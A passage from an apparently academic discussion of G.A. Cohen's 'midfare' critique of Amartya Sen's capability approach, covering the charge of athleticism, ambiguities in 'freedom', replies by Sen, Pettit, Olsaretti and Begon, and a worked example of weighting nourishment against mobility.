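| Feeling warm in a coat | Yes | Yes | The sensation is, the enjoyment is not |
| A headache that stops after a tablet | Yes | The relief is itself utility | No, but better sleep as a result is |
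| Good health, if welfare is an objective list | Partly | It is part of welfare | Yes, and also welfare |
| Vitamin D from sunlight | Not in the economist's sense | Sometimes, later | Yes |
| Low iron that nobody has noticed | Yes, through a poor diet | Not yet, in how she feels | Yes |
| A distant forest that survives | No state of the person changes | The man's preference is satisfied | No |
| Lungs damaged by cigarettes | Yes | Yes, for the worse | Yes, a bad state |
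| Weight lost through grief | Partly, through eating less | Yes, later on | Yes |

The narrower definition leaves out some of what matters in mental illness. A drug for depression may restore a patient's sleep, appetite and concentration, which we can describe without asking whether she enjoys them. If it also lifts her mood, that improvement counts as utility, not midfare, even though for many patients it is the main reason for taking the drug. A second patient might sleep, eat and work normally and still be wretched. If we compared only midfare, we would rank her level with a healthy person.

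## Cohen's charge that capability is too athletic

Midfare does not include a patient's mood, but Cohen argues that Sen's category, capability, leaves out far more, including most of what food and clothing do for a baby.

Cohen makes this argument in the third section of *Equality of What?*, alongside two other complaints. He thinks that "capability" is a bad name for what goods do to people, and that Sen uses several important expressions in two senses. He also thinks that Sen gives freedom and activity too large a place in well-being, a mistake he calls "athleticism". One can accept some of these complaints and reject others, since a correct theory may have a bad name.

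### The baby, the drip and the malaria programme

A couple feed their three-month-old daughter and zip her into a padded suit before they take her out in the snow. The food helps her put on weight, and the suit keeps her temperature at 37°C. She may not enjoy any of this, and many babies scream while being dressed. But as Begon (2015) points out in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, we do not think people should feed and clothe babies only for the sake of the babies' utility. So the baby gets midfare from these goods, but she has not exercised any capability to get it, because she cannot cook, shop or dress herself.

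Being warm is not an ability, and a person can be kept warm without using one, so Cohen thinks "capability" is too narrow a name for what goods do to people.

Feeding is an imperfect example, because a baby has to suck and swallow, which could be called exercising a capability. Cohen therefore adds the examples of clothing a baby, which requires nothing from her, and of a hospital drip that feeds a patient through a vein.

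Adults on a drip, like babies, are nourished by what someone else does. This answers an opponent who says that we look at whether babies are fed only because they cannot yet make choices about food. A conscious adult may have agreed to the drip, and agreeing is something she does, but her agreement only permits the nurse to act and does not itself nourish her. A patient who arrived at the hospital unconscious has not agreed to anything.

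Malaria is an even better example, because it involves healthy adults who can look after themselves. Suppose a government eliminates malaria from a district by draining the marshes and spraying the houses. A farmer who voted against the programme, a visitor who has never heard of it, and a girl born there five years later are all free from malaria, although none of them did anything to bring this about.

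A defender of Sen's word could reply that the baby does have a capability, because she is able to be nourished when there is milk in the house. That is true, but it only describes what could happen to her. A houseplant is able to be watered in the same sense. An adult with food can also nourish himself, which the baby cannot do.

The difference matters a great deal if nobody feeds the baby. If her parents leave her in a cot beside a full refrigerator, she is able to be nourished, since there is milk and her body could absorb it, but she is starving. An adult beside the same refrigerator has a real opportunity to eat, and we may think it is his own business if he chooses not to. The baby has no such opportunity and will be all right only if someone feeds her.

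Sen could also answer that "capability" is a technical term, which he may define as he likes. Physicists say that a man who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, and people accept this as a technical use of "work". Sen's formal definition does cover the baby. If her parents feed her, being nourished is on the list of functionings she achieves. That may be the only list in her capability set, because she doesn't choose anything.

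But then "capability" no longer means something she can do. A reader who takes the word in its ordinary sense will overlook her or assume that her benefit involves freedom. The name is therefore misleading, but this does not yet show that Sen was wrong about anything else.

The name "capability" seemed natural partly because Sen introduced it with the case of a man who cannot walk. That man lacks an ability, so for him the missing midfare and the missing capability are the same thing. If Sen had begun with an underfed infant or a village with malaria, he would probably have chosen a different word.

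### Functioning, getting and freedom

Cohen also accuses Sen of equivocation, which means using an expression in two senses as if it had only one. Many words have several senses, which is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when an argument is convincing only because the sense changes halfway through.

"Functioning" is one of Cohen's examples. Sen sometimes uses it for activities, such as reading or cycling, and sometimes for all desirable states, including being well nourished. If we do not notice the difference, we might accept this argument:

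1. Goods matter because of the functionings they make possible.
2. Functionings are things that people do.
3. So goods matter because of what they enable people to do.

The first premise is plausible if "functionings" includes states such as the baby's warmth, but the second is true only if the word excludes them. Although Sen does not argue this crudely, a reader who moves between the two senses can reach the conclusion without noticing that it leaves out the baby.

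Cohen finds a similar ambiguity in Sen's talk of what people "get out of" goods. To get something out of a thing can mean to extract it, as a cook gets juice out of a lemon by squeezing. It can also mean to receive it, as a baby gets warmth out of a padded suit while lying still. The verb "get" is ambiguous even on its own, since we can get a parcel by fetching it from the depot or by being at home when the courier rings.

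The ambiguity matters for Sen's point that people get different amounts out of the same goods. Ben is worse nourished than Ana on the same food. If "get out of" means "extract", Ben sounds less skilled than Ana at using food, when in fact he needs more of it.

Cohen returned to the subject in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*. Begon quotes his remark that "there are many benefits I get which I do not literally succeed in getting".

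The most important ambiguous word is "freedom". A woman who is free to choose whether to eat has an option, while a woman who is free from hunger has enough food. "Free from" means "without", as in "the road is free from ice". The two freedoms often occur together, but a person can have either without the other.

| | Free to choose whether to eat | Free from hunger |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who sits down to dinner | Yes | Yes |
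| A rich man who fasts | Yes | No |
| A baby whose parents feed her | No | Yes |
| A man with no food and no money | No | No |

Cohen uses the rich man to show the difference. He is free to choose whether to eat, and he has used that freedom to decline freedom from hunger. If these were the same freedom, he would have to both have it and lack it. (Hunger here means going without enough food. The pangs may fade after a few days, but he is still short of food.)

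The two freedoms can also conflict. Prison doctors who force-feed a hunger striker free him from hunger by taking away his freedom to choose whether to eat. Recording this as a gain in freedom, without saying which freedom, would be very misleading.

Sen needs a separate argument to show that egalitarians should care about people's freedom to choose whether to eat, as well as whether they have enough to eat. Famine is terrible because its victims are not free from hunger, but this only gives us a reason to care about whether they have enough to eat. It would be just as true of a population of babies, who could not choose whether to eat even in a year of plenty.

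The rich man's case provides such an argument. Few people think he has a claim to help with getting food, although his body may be as short of it as a poor man's. The best explanation is that he could eat if he wanted to. So Cohen's complaint shows that examples of hunger and disease support a concern with freedom less directly than the phrases "freedom from hunger" and "freedom from malaria" suggest, but it does not show that freedom is unimportant.

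### Ability and achievement in well-being

Cohen's most serious complaint is about what Sen claims as well as how he words it. Sen wrote that "the central feature of well-being is the ability to achieve valuable functionings". Cohen thinks this overrates both freedom, because it makes an ability central, and activity, because it describes valuable states as things people achieve.

Suppose that Rosa and Dan live in a village with malaria, and that each has a bed net that gives complete protection. Rosa hangs hers every night, but Dan rarely bothers and catches malaria twice a year. Both are able to avoid the disease, so if this freedom were the central feature of well-being, they would be equally well off in the respect that matters most, even though only Dan has fevers and anaemia.

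The ministry then sprays the village and the mosquitoes disappear. Dan's health improves a great deal, although he could have avoided malaria even before the spraying. Some of the improvement will show up in his other abilities, but he is also less ill, which we would miss if we looked only at what he is able to do.

Sen's sentence is about well-being, and a person can be badly off through his own fault. So even if Dan had only himself to blame for his fevers, that is no reason to say he was as well off as Rosa. It may justify denying that he had a claim to help, but that is a question about justice.

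"Achieve" implies effort and success, but much of what makes life go well requires neither. A man may sleep soundly, recover from flu in bed, or have a friend who brings him soup. If we say that he achieves his sleep and his recovery, then "achieve" means no more than "have", and the claim that well-being consists in achievement no longer implies that well-being involves activity.

Cohen, whose best-known book is about Marx's theory of history, connects this emphasis with Marx. He says Sen associates capability with the Marxist idea that people fulfil their potential through activity, rather than the idea that the highest good is passive consumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some independent support for the connection. It reports that Sen sees strong links between his approach and the work of Aristotle, Adam Smith and Marx, and that he cites Marx's concern that individuals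 should dominate chance and circumstances, not be dominated by them. The line comes from *The German Ideology*, which Marx wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845–46.

A malaria programme partly fits Marx's ideal. When a society gets rid of the disease, people have taken control of a circumstance that used to control them, but a girl born five years later has not taken control of anything. The ideal can therefore describe what a society has done without describing what each member has done, and someone who admires it need not think the girl's health is worth less because she did not work for it.

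The contrast between activity and passive consumption also leaves out much of midfare. The baby in her padded suit is warm without fulfilling her potential through activity, but it would be strange to call her a consumer who has made pleasure her highest good. If we think these are the only two pictures of a good life, we may choose activity because consumption seems shallow, and overlook states such as warmth and health that fit neither.

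In his 1994 review, Cohen distinguished two things that may be valuable when someone exercises freedom successfully. One is that the world is as the person wants it to be, and the other is that the person has made it so. He thought the second sometimes does not matter much. This seems right for malaria, since most people want to be free from it and would not mind if the ministry got rid of it for them.

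In other cases it matters a lot who does the work. A woman who wants to climb a mountain would not be satisfied if someone carried her to the top, and an apology that a man's secretary writes for him is worth less than one he writes himself. These cases show that activity is sometimes part of well-being, which Cohen can accept. He counts capability as a desirable part of midfare, and says only that Sen gives freedom and activity too much weight. The examples support a mixed view, on which bringing good things about ourselves matters a lot for some of them and hardly at all for others.

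### Concern for midfare or concern for freedom

According to Cohen, Sen mistook his concern for midfare for a concern for freedom. Sen saw correctly that measures of goods and of utility both miss something, and he called what they miss "capability". Since capability is a kind of freedom, the other theories then seemed to have neglected freedom.

We can test this explanation by removing either the nourishment or the choice whether to eat, and asking whether our concern remains. The baby cannot choose whether to eat, but we care about her nourishment as much as anyone's, so our concern for her is not about freedom. The rich man who fasts has the choice but not the nourishment, and we are much less concerned about him, so freedom does seem to matter in his case. Cohen's explanation is therefore more convincing for babies, patients and malaria than for adults who can decide for themselves whether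 to eat.

However, if the rich man fasts for several weeks, his muscles will waste, and he will be in worse physical condition than someone who eats. He may think the fast is worth it. His choice explains why we do not owe him a meal, but it does not make his body any better nourished. As with Dan, we need to separate how well off a person is from what others owe him.

Someone could avoid Cohen's complaint about well-being by saying, as Begon does, that capability is only what governments should provide, and that other things also make a life go well. Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended". Neither answer makes the sentence about "the central feature of well-being" true as Cohen understood it.

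Simply defining freedom more broadly does not help either. Olsaretti (2005) summarises the criticism as a dilemma, which she rejects, that the capability approach either defines freedom too broadly or depends on an implausibly active view of well-being. If freedom requires control, the farmer who voted against the malaria programme benefits from it without exercising his freedom, and anyone who makes freedom central to well-being will underrate that benefit.

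On what Cohen calls a weak reading of freedom, a person is free whenever things are as he would choose them to be. Vallentyne's woman in a coma is then free to be nourished if others would feed her, and the farmer is free from malaria as long as he would choose to be. But a man could also become freer in his sleep because someone had done him a favour, without gaining any new power to do anything. The weak reading includes the benefits that the stricter one leaves out, but only because it counts having what one wants as freedom, however one comes to have it.

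The dilemma is strongest against someone who thinks that a single word must cover everything valuable in a person's condition. A theorist who accepts two categories can keep "freedom" for control and say that people also benefit in ways they do not control, which is roughly Cohen's own position.

### Equal capability to reach every desirable state

Cohen also tries to state Sen's proposal in its best form. He suggests that it calls for equality of capability, in the ordinary sense of the word, to achieve functionings, in a broad sense that includes all desirable states. This removes the ambiguity by giving each word one meaning. On this version, people should be equal in what they can do to bring about good states, which need not be activities.

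On this version, being free from malaria counts even though it is not an activity. Rosa can bring it about by hanging her net, so it is one of her capabilities. The rich man who fasts is not deprived, because he is capable of being well fed. Being happy and being out of pain are desirable states too, so this version goes beyond midfare and includes part of utility. It can explain why Cohen's patient who moves only with severe pain has a claim to the expensive drug, since he cannot bring about a life without that pain unless he gets the drug.

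But the proposal still leaves out good states that a person is in and could not have brought about herself. Suppose that Amina and Bisi live in different villages and that neither can afford a bed net or anything else that would protect her. The ministry sprays Amina's village and not Bisi's. Amina is now free from malaria, and Bisi has it. If we ask only what each woman can do to protect herself, we would have to conclude that they are equal in this respect, because neither can do anything.

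In a sense Amina has gained a capability, as a defender might say, because she can now avoid malaria by staying where she is. But staying protects her only because the ministry has already removed the mosquitoes, so the capability follows from the benefit. Her bedridden neighbour benefits just as much, though he has no choice about whether to stay. The baby has no choice either, and is warm because her parents dressed her.

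The omission would matter in practice. An official who measured only what people could do for themselves would credit the spraying in Amina's village only with what healthier people could do afterwards. If he had to choose between spraying and giving out nets that half the villagers would not use, he might choose the nets, because they give everyone a new ability. An official who also counted the states people were in would see that the spraying left fewer villagers ill. Cohen's proposal avoids the omission by counting what people have as well as what they can get.

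### What a change of words would settle

Cohen's complaint about the name would disappear if Sen wrote "midfare" where he meant what goods do to people, "option" where he meant what a person can choose, and "well fed" instead of "free from hunger".

The equivocation would also disappear, but some of the arguments might no longer work. "Famine leaves people badly fed, so we should care about their options" is not a good argument as it stands, because its premise does not mention options. The editor would have found a gap that the word "freedom" had hidden, and she would have to ask Sen for another premise. He could supply one, perhaps from the case of the rich man who fasts.

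She would have most trouble with the sentence about the central feature of well-being. If she wrote that this feature is having the option of valuable states, Cohen's objection would apply in full, because Dan had the option of good health but was ill. If she wrote that it is being in valuable states or having the option of them, Cohen could accept the sentence, but it would no longer give freedom a special place. So the rewording avoids the charge of athleticism only if Sen meant the second version.

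The evidence about what Sen meant is mixed. His choice of "ability" and "achieve", and his use of Marx, support Cohen's reading. But his examples of functionings include digesting a meal, which nobody does by an effort of will.

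## Replies in defence of capability

In his 1993 chapter "Capability and Well-Being", Sen replied that Cohen's midfare was what he had already been calling functionings. He denied that he had ever meant to make well-being a matter of exertion, and thought that his words "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen.

### Whether midfare is the same as functioning

Cohen had already rejected the idea that midfare is the same as functionings. He wrote that what goods do to people is neither what people are able to do with the goods nor what they actually do with them. If functionings are things that people do, he is right, since a padded suit warms a baby who does nothing with it.

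Sen's definition is wider than that. In the same chapter, as quoted by Pettit (2001) in *Capability and Freedom*, Sen defines functionings as parts of the state of a person, in particular the things that the person "manages to do or be in leading a life". The baby's warmth is part of her state, but it would be odd to say that she manages to be warm, or that a farmer manages to be free from malaria after the ministry has sprayed his house. Cohen therefore had some excuse for his reading.

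If we take "manages to be" to mean "is", Sen's reply works for most of the states that Cohen had in mind. Nourishment, warmth and freedom from malaria then all count as functionings. Happiness and natural good eyesight are functionings but not midfare, though neither matters much in a dispute about hunger and disease.

Sen objected that midfare cannot distinguish a rich person who fasts from a poor person who starves, because their bodies may be equally short of food. This would be a fair objection if midfare were the same as functionings, as Sen takes it to be. But Cohen also counts as midfare the abilities that goods give a person, whether or not the person uses them. The rich person's full larder gives them an ability to eat that the poor person lacks. Begon calls Sen's objection uncharitable, since Cohen makes freedom an important element of midfare.

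Sen could also have distinguished the two people by their functionings, because he counts choosing as a functioning. According to Crocker, Sen treats it as a mental functioning in its own right, while Martha Nussbaum treats it only as the voluntary side of other functionings. Nussbaum also thinks that processes that involve no choice, such as a sleeper's digestion, fall short of human functioning. Cohen aimed his complaint about babies and drips at Sen, but it applies more directly to Nussbaum's concept of functioning.

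### Lists, sets and refined functionings

Sen's formal apparatus shows exactly how a person who fasts differs from one who starves. Suppose only two states matter, being nourished and being mobile, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). A person's achieved functionings are then a pair of numbers, with nourishment first. Someone who is mobile but undernourished achieves (0,1).

A man who fasts could have eaten, so his capability set is {(0,1), (1,1)}. A starving man has no food, so his set is {(0,1)}. The table adds two well-fed women and uses illustrative values of 10 for (1,1) and 4 for (0,1).

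| | Achieved list | Capability set | Value of the achieved list | Value of the best list in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who eats but could fast | (1,1) | {(0,1), (1,1)} | 10 | 10 |
| A woman whose carers make her eat | (1,1) | {(1,1)} | 10 | 10 |
| A man who fasts but could eat | (0,1) | {(0,1), (1,1)} | 4 | 10 |
| A man who starves | (0,1) | {(0,1)} | 4 | 4 |

Sen calls it an elementary evaluation when we value a whole set by the value of one of its members, such as the list that the person achieves or the best list in the set. The man who fasts is as badly off as the man who starves if we use the achieved list, but as well off as the woman who eats if we use the best list. The second conclusion is mistaken in the same way as the claim that Dan, who rarely hangs his bed net and keeps catching malaria, is as well off as Rosa.

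Neither column distinguishes the woman who eats freely from the woman whose carers make her eat. Standard consumer theory has the same limitation, as Sen pointed out. On that theory, a set of options is worth only as much as the best one, so a shopper loses nothing if every option disappears except the one she was going to choose.

Sen's remedy is to include the options in the description of what a person achieves. He writes a refined functioning as x/S, meaning the list x chosen from the set S. Fasting is then (0,1)/{(0,1), (1,1)}, and starving is (0,1)/{(0,1)}, since the starving man has no alternative. Each of the four people in the table has a different refined functioning. An elementary evaluation of these can take account of freedom, because each one includes the whole set of options.

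Cohen has no reason to reject this notation, since x and S both describe midfare to the extent that goods produce them. Sen combines the two facts into one achievement, fasting, whereas Cohen lists them separately.

Whether the refinement changes anyone's well-being depends on whether choice is worth something in itself. If it isn't, the refined functionings have the same values as the plain ones (10, 10, 4 and 4), and we can judge well-being without the capability set. The set would still be useful for other purposes. A doctor who wants to know whose muscles are wasting needs only the achieved functionings, but an official deciding whom to send food to needs to know who could already eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that an evaluation has to look at both functionings and capability.

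Suppose that having a decent alternative is worth 1. The four values become 11, 10, 5 and 4. The man who fasts is now slightly better off than the man who starves, which many people will find right, but he is still much worse off than the woman whose carers make her eat. For him to overtake her, having an alternative would have to be worth more than 6, the difference between being nourished and not.

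Cohen's charge of athleticism concerns how much value choice has, since he never denied that it has some. Sen's earlier claim that the ability to achieve functionings is the central feature of well-being holds only if choice has a lot of value, but Sen's reply to Cohen requires only that it have some.

According to Pettit, Sen thinks choice is valuable in two ways. Freedom matters alongside the other things a person achieves, which the extra 1 represents. Those other things are also better when the person achieves them freely. On this view, the woman who chooses her dinner gets more from being nourished than the woman whose carers make her eat, even apart from the value of having options.

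Free choice more plausibly adds to the value of being nourished only for people who are able to choose, and who lose something when others decide for them. If it added value for everyone, being nourished would do less for a baby, who cannot choose her milk, than for an adult, which is hard to believe.

We also cannot measure the value of choice by counting options. The starving man could stay in bed until his legs weakened, so strictly his capability set also contains (0,0), but this option is worth nothing to him. Sen accepts the point. In reply to the political philosopher Ian Carter, he argued that the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values the things. So a measure of capability needs a ranking of states just as much as a measure of midfare does.

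### Benefits that other people secure

Sen replied to the charge of athleticism by arguing that a person can achieve something without having actively chosen it herself. Other people's choices can greatly help her to live as she would like, and public policy can expand her capability. He therefore thought that "freedom from malaria" need not be mere rhetoric. People would choose to avoid the disease if they could, and a public programme against it lets them live as they would have chosen.

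He had taken a similar view of liberty ten years earlier. In 1983 he wrote that the police serve his liberty when they prevent street crime, since he does not want to be mugged, even though they have the control and he does not. He also discussed an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she would have refused it, even though they think she is less likely to recover without it. The doctors seem to have respected her liberty, although she made no choice.

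Cohen answered in his 1994 review, part of which appears in the Princeton collection as *Sen on Capability, Freedom, and Control*. He argued that a person can get what she would have chosen without controlling whether she gets it. He said we may "unambivalently welcome" it when the world happens to match our will, but he thought Sen was wrong to call this freedom.

Suppose two villages, Eastmarsh and Westmarsh, both suffer from malaria. The people of Eastmarsh petition the ministry, which drains their marsh. A company drains the marsh at Westmarsh to build a golf course, without considering mosquitoes. Everyone in both villages would have chosen to be rid of malaria, so if freedom means having what one would have chosen, both villages have gained the same freedom. But if the people of Westmarsh had wanted to keep their marsh, the company would have drained it anyway.

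Cohen's objection seems right about Westmarsh but is less convincing about the unconscious patient, whose wishes determined what the doctors did. A defender of Sen therefore needs an account of freedom that covers the patient's case but not Westmarsh.

### Preferences that settle what happens

Pettit, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, granted that Cohen's criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. On Sen's view, people would then flourish only by keeping a tight grip on their affairs, like health-conscious holidaymakers who rise early, walk hard and never lie in the sun. Pettit argued that Sen's idea of freedom does not require this.

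Pettit starts from the word "decisive" in Sen's "liberal paradox" of 1970. Sen proved that no rule for combining individual preferences into a consistent social ranking can work for every pattern of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and leave at least two people decisive about something in their own personal sphere.

Pettit distinguishes two senses in which a person can be decisive between A and B. Decisive choice requires that she be able to choose between them. Decisive preference requires only that what she would have chosen determines the result. Pettit follows Sen in thinking that decisive preference is enough for freedom. By a preference he means a disposition to choose, which a person still has while unconscious.

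The person must get what she prefers because she prefers it, which excludes the golf course. Pettit allows that her preference can have its effect in several ways. Others may follow her instructions, or they may guess what she wants and expect to lose their jobs if they guess wrong. She may also go along with an arrangement only because it gives her what she wants, and would have it changed if it stopped doing so. Until then she need not do anything, and Pettit says that her preference has "virtual" control.

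Her preference must also be decisive whatever its content. She is free to choose between A and B only if she would get A if she preferred A, and B if she preferred B. Otherwise, Pettit argues, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

A case in Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (reposted in 2020) supports this requirement. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to leave the house. Sen thinks they violate her freedom, although she does what she would have chosen. On Pettit's account, she is not free in this matter because they would have made her go out even if she had preferred to stay at home.

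Requiring that an outcome depend on the person's preference makes it harder to answer Cohen's own examples. A girl who grows up in a district where the ministry has eliminated malaria cannot catch the disease at home, whatever she prefers. Hardly anyone would want to catch it, but the test is what would happen if someone did. Police protection also fails the test, because the police would protect a man from robbers even if he hoped to be robbed for the insurance money.

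Pettit answers that people generally share the wish for safe streets, and that the police would have to change their ways if they stopped responding to what citizens want. On this view, citizens control the police collectively rather than individually. Pettit accepts that democratic institutions may only approximate freedom as decisive preference, in a modest and collective form.

Babies are an even harder case. A baby has at most a slight disposition to choose between the padded suit and no suit, and if she screams because she prefers no suit, her parents are right to put it on her anyway. Pettit could say that she has good "functioning prospects", his term for how well a person functions and can expect to go on functioning, though she does not yet have the capability. But he would then agree with Cohen that goods benefit people in ways that are not capabilities, and they would disagree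 only about how much weight capability should have.

### The oil-rich ruler

Pettit suggests that in normal circumstances capability may have "lexical" priority over functioning prospects, which means that no improvement in how people function, however large, would justify a loss of capability. He admits that the importance of being able to opt out will not persuade everyone of this. Critics such as Arneson can reply that the freedom to neglect oneself is a luxury if people end up less well fed and less healthy because of it.

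Pettit therefore adds another requirement, which he thinks Sen's argument supports although Sen does not state it. A free person's preference must be decisive independently of anyone's favour. Pettit imagines a ruler with an enormous oil income who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend it on his poor subjects. They get generous supplies of food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. The ruler is happy for them to decline any of this and is likely to remain generous.

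Pettit thinks that these people have good functioning prospects but lack capability, because everything they have depends on the ruler's will. In a variation on the case, they can secure their future benefits by flattering the ruler and his family. Pettit expects most readers to find this repellent, although he accepts that flattery may be better than starvation. He also criticises Cohen for treating whatever people have as something they have access to, however they came to have it.

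The example shows that well-fed people who may refuse their food can still have a serious complaint. It is less clear that they lack capability in Sen's sense. Suppose a neighbouring country provides the same services under laws that no single person can repeal. In both countries, someone who eats could have fasted, so everyone has the set {(0,1), (1,1)}. Their refined functionings are also the same. If the ruler's subjects are worse off, the difference does not appear in Sen's notation.

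The main problem is that one person has this kind of power over the others, rather than that the subjects' options are less secure. If the ruler had a one-in-ten chance each year of losing interest, the subjects would have about a one-in-three chance of losing their services within four years. A forecast of midfare over those years would include this risk. Pettit also assumes that the ruler is reliable, so his objection cannot rest mainly on the risk.

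The same objection applies to equal incomes that the ruler could take away at will, and to happiness that depends on his favour. Dependence on a powerful person is therefore an additional reason to object to how people get something, whether egalitarians measure goods, midfare, capability or utility, so it does not by itself favour capability.

Pettit's conclusion supports this reading. He connects favour-independence with an older republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if she lives under the power of a master, even a kind one who never interferes. On this view, a wife whose powerful husband treats her well is unfree, and so are villagers who rely on a landlord's goodwill. Pettit had defended this idea in a 1997 book, and one can accept it without using the concept of capability.

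Sen did not accept the new requirement. Begon describes an example from Sen's 2001 reply, in which a disabled woman can leave her house and move about freely whenever she wants, either because volunteers always help her or because she has servants who must obey her. Sen says that she has the capability in both cases. This seems the clearer way to use the word. If the volunteers' help gave her no capability, we would have to class her with a woman whom nobody helps and who never gets out. We can say instead that she is able to go out but has no right to the help she needs. Begon disagrees, at least about public policy, because the volunteers may stop coming and a woman who has to keep their goodwill does not have the respect due to her.

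Pettit considers whether it would be enough to assure people of good functioning without letting them opt out. He doubts that good functioning can be assured this way, because a power that can stop people from opting out can presumably also stop them from opting in. Smallpox seems to be a counterexample. The World Health Organization announced in 1980 that the disease no longer occurred naturally. People now cannot catch it even if they want to, and no ruler could bring it back just by losing interest in their health.

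Giving capability lexical priority is also hard to accept. Suppose that the ruler's flights to foreign hospitals save twenty more patients a year than the clinics a constitutional government could afford. Lexical priority would require us to choose the clinics even if the flights saved two thousand more. It seems more reasonable to say that independence from the ruler matters a great deal, but that enough lives could outweigh it.

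### Endorsing what one has

Olsaretti defends capability without giving freedom this kind of priority. She argues, in Begon's summary, that a functioning adds to a person's well-being only if the person endorses it. People are more likely to endorse what they have chosen freely, and they are better able to choose something freely if they could also have gone without it. Governments should therefore provide capabilities instead of trying to make people function well.

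She counts a person as endorsing a functioning as long as nobody forces it on him, even if he doesn't choose or control it. A farmer who is content to live without malaria therefore benefits fully from the spraying even though he had no part in it, so her view is not athletic in Cohen's sense.

Begon objects that the standard is too low, since people who are content only because someone has brainwashed or hypnotised them may meet it. She also objects that Olsaretti values freedom only as a means to endorsement, so a government that found a more effective means would no longer have a reason to leave people free. Olsaretti replies that we lack the information to identify when force would eventually produce endorsement. Begon thinks this is weak protection against paternalism, because it depends on our ignorance.

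The baby in her padded suit is a difficulty here too. Her parents put it on her while she screams, so if well-being required endorsement, being warm would not make her better off. Olsaretti could limit the requirement to people old enough to accept or reject what happens to them.

The requirement also seems too strong for adults. If a man joins a sect that prizes weakness and his family feeds him by force, we may think they wrong him, but his body still benefits from the food. Denying this would make the value of nourishment depend on his attitude, as utility does.

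### What a government may aim at

Begon's own defence accepts more of Cohen's criticism. She agrees with him that freedom requires control and that people benefit from many things they don't control. But she thinks this does not count against capability as an aim of public policy, because liberal governments should respect people as agents who can plan their own lives, even if some other policy would produce more well-being.

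Begon uses "control" to mean that a person's choice or preference determines the outcome, whatever that choice or preference is and without depending on anyone's permission. She adds that the person must have formed it without coercion, knowing the relevant facts and after careful thought.

She does not regard freedom from malaria as a capability, but she thinks governments have reasons to promote it as a means to capabilities. People cannot be secure in their ability to stay healthy if there is malaria where they live. Similarly, freedom from hunger allows a worker to leave a job he hates without starving, and someone who has eaten properly can think more clearly about what to do.

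Begon thinks that a ministry should not eliminate malaria from a district without consulting the people who live there. She compares this with sterilisation, which a woman may choose for the sake of other options but a government may not choose for her. No villager can have sole control over a marsh that the whole village shares, because the others would then have none. So the villagers have to decide as a group, and each has control by taking part in the decision. Begon calls this a collective capability.

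The comparison with sterilisation is strained, because sterilisation takes away something that many people value, while eliminating malaria takes away only the chance of being ill. Begon recognises this and also gives the example of an industrial development that brings badly needed jobs but spoils the countryside. Residents should clearly have a say in that decision. People should also have a say about insecticide, if only because it may have side effects and the ministry wants to spray it in their homes.

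But suppose a ministry sprays without asking, and as a result a hundred fewer children die of malaria. The ministry was wrong not to consult the villagers, but few of them would wish it had done nothing. Someone who counted only the villagers' control over the decision would record a loss and miss the children's lives. Begon can count those lives as a benefit, because she does not claim that only control matters to how people's lives go. She would still say that the ministry had failed in its duty to treat the villagers as agents.

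Governments also need information about people's states to carry out the policies they have chosen. Suppose two villages both vote for spraying, but the ministry can afford to spray only one this year. The villagers have had equal control over the decision to ask for spraying. The ministry will presumably begin with the village where more people are ill.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher known for her work on Kant, commented on Cohen's and Sen's papers in *The Quality of Life*. She too distinguished what is good for people from what a state may aim at. A state acts by coercion, so even if something is good for a person, it does not follow that the state may make her have it. This gives liberals a reason to offer people capabilities and let them decide what to do with them. A liberal can hold this view and still agree with Cohen that much of a person's well-being is passive.

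The argument from coercion is most convincing when the state would have to coerce the person it is trying to help, as when prison doctors force-feed a hunger striker. It has less force when the state taxes some people to treat others who are glad of the treatment. The state isn't coercing the patients, and the taxpayers would have to pay whether the money bought health or only the opportunity for it. Young children cannot yet make the choices that the argument is meant to protect, so a government that wants them to be able to choose later has to aim directly at keeping them fed and healthy and teaching them to read.

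## Ranking midfare states, and what Cohen would equalise

Suppose one child eats well but cannot read, and another reads well but often goes hungry. To say which child is worse off, we have to weigh nourishment against reading. The definition of midfare does not supply the weights, and the bodily conditions and abilities that make up midfare have no common unit. The problem looks smaller for goods and utility. Market prices turn the goods a person owns into a sum of money, and if one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, a level of utility is already a single number.

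### Two scores for three people

Suppose we score three people from 0 to 10 for nourishment and for mobility, leaving aside how anyone would obtain the scores. X has 8 for nourishment and 6 for mobility, Y has 7 and 5, and Z has 5 and 9. X scores higher than Y on both, so X is better off than Y whatever positive weights we give the two scores. Z is the least nourished but the most mobile, so Z's place in the ranking depends on the weights.

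Let w be the weight of nourishment, between 0 and 1, so that mobility has the weight 1 − w. The totals are:

- X: 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w
- Y: 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w
- Z: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

X ranks above Z when 6 + 2w is greater than 9 − 4w, that is, when w is above 1/2. Y ranks above Z only when w is above 2/3. When w is exactly 2/3, one point of nourishment is worth two points of mobility, so Y's two-point lead over Z in nourishment offsets its four-point deficit in mobility.

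| Weight of nourishment | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | X and Z level, then Y |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | X, Z, Y |
| 2/3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | X, then Y and Z level |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | X, Y, Z |

If people agree only that the weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8, they agree that X ranks highest, but the order of Y and Z stays open. An egalitarian most needs to compare Y and Z, because she wants to know who is worst off. The partial ranking still helps her. If she has one place on an aid programme, she knows not to give it to X, and she can choose between Y and Z by asking whom the programme would help more, or by drawing lots.

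Sen accepted such gaps deliberately. Arneson, in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, quotes his remark that "incompleteness is not an embarrassment". Sen thought that principles should take account of all the morally relevant information, even if they then fail to rank every pair of alternatives. We can easily get a complete ranking by leaving something out. If we ignore mobility, X, Y and Z have 8, 7 and 5, and we can rank all three, but the ranking no longer reflects the fact that Y can hardly get about.

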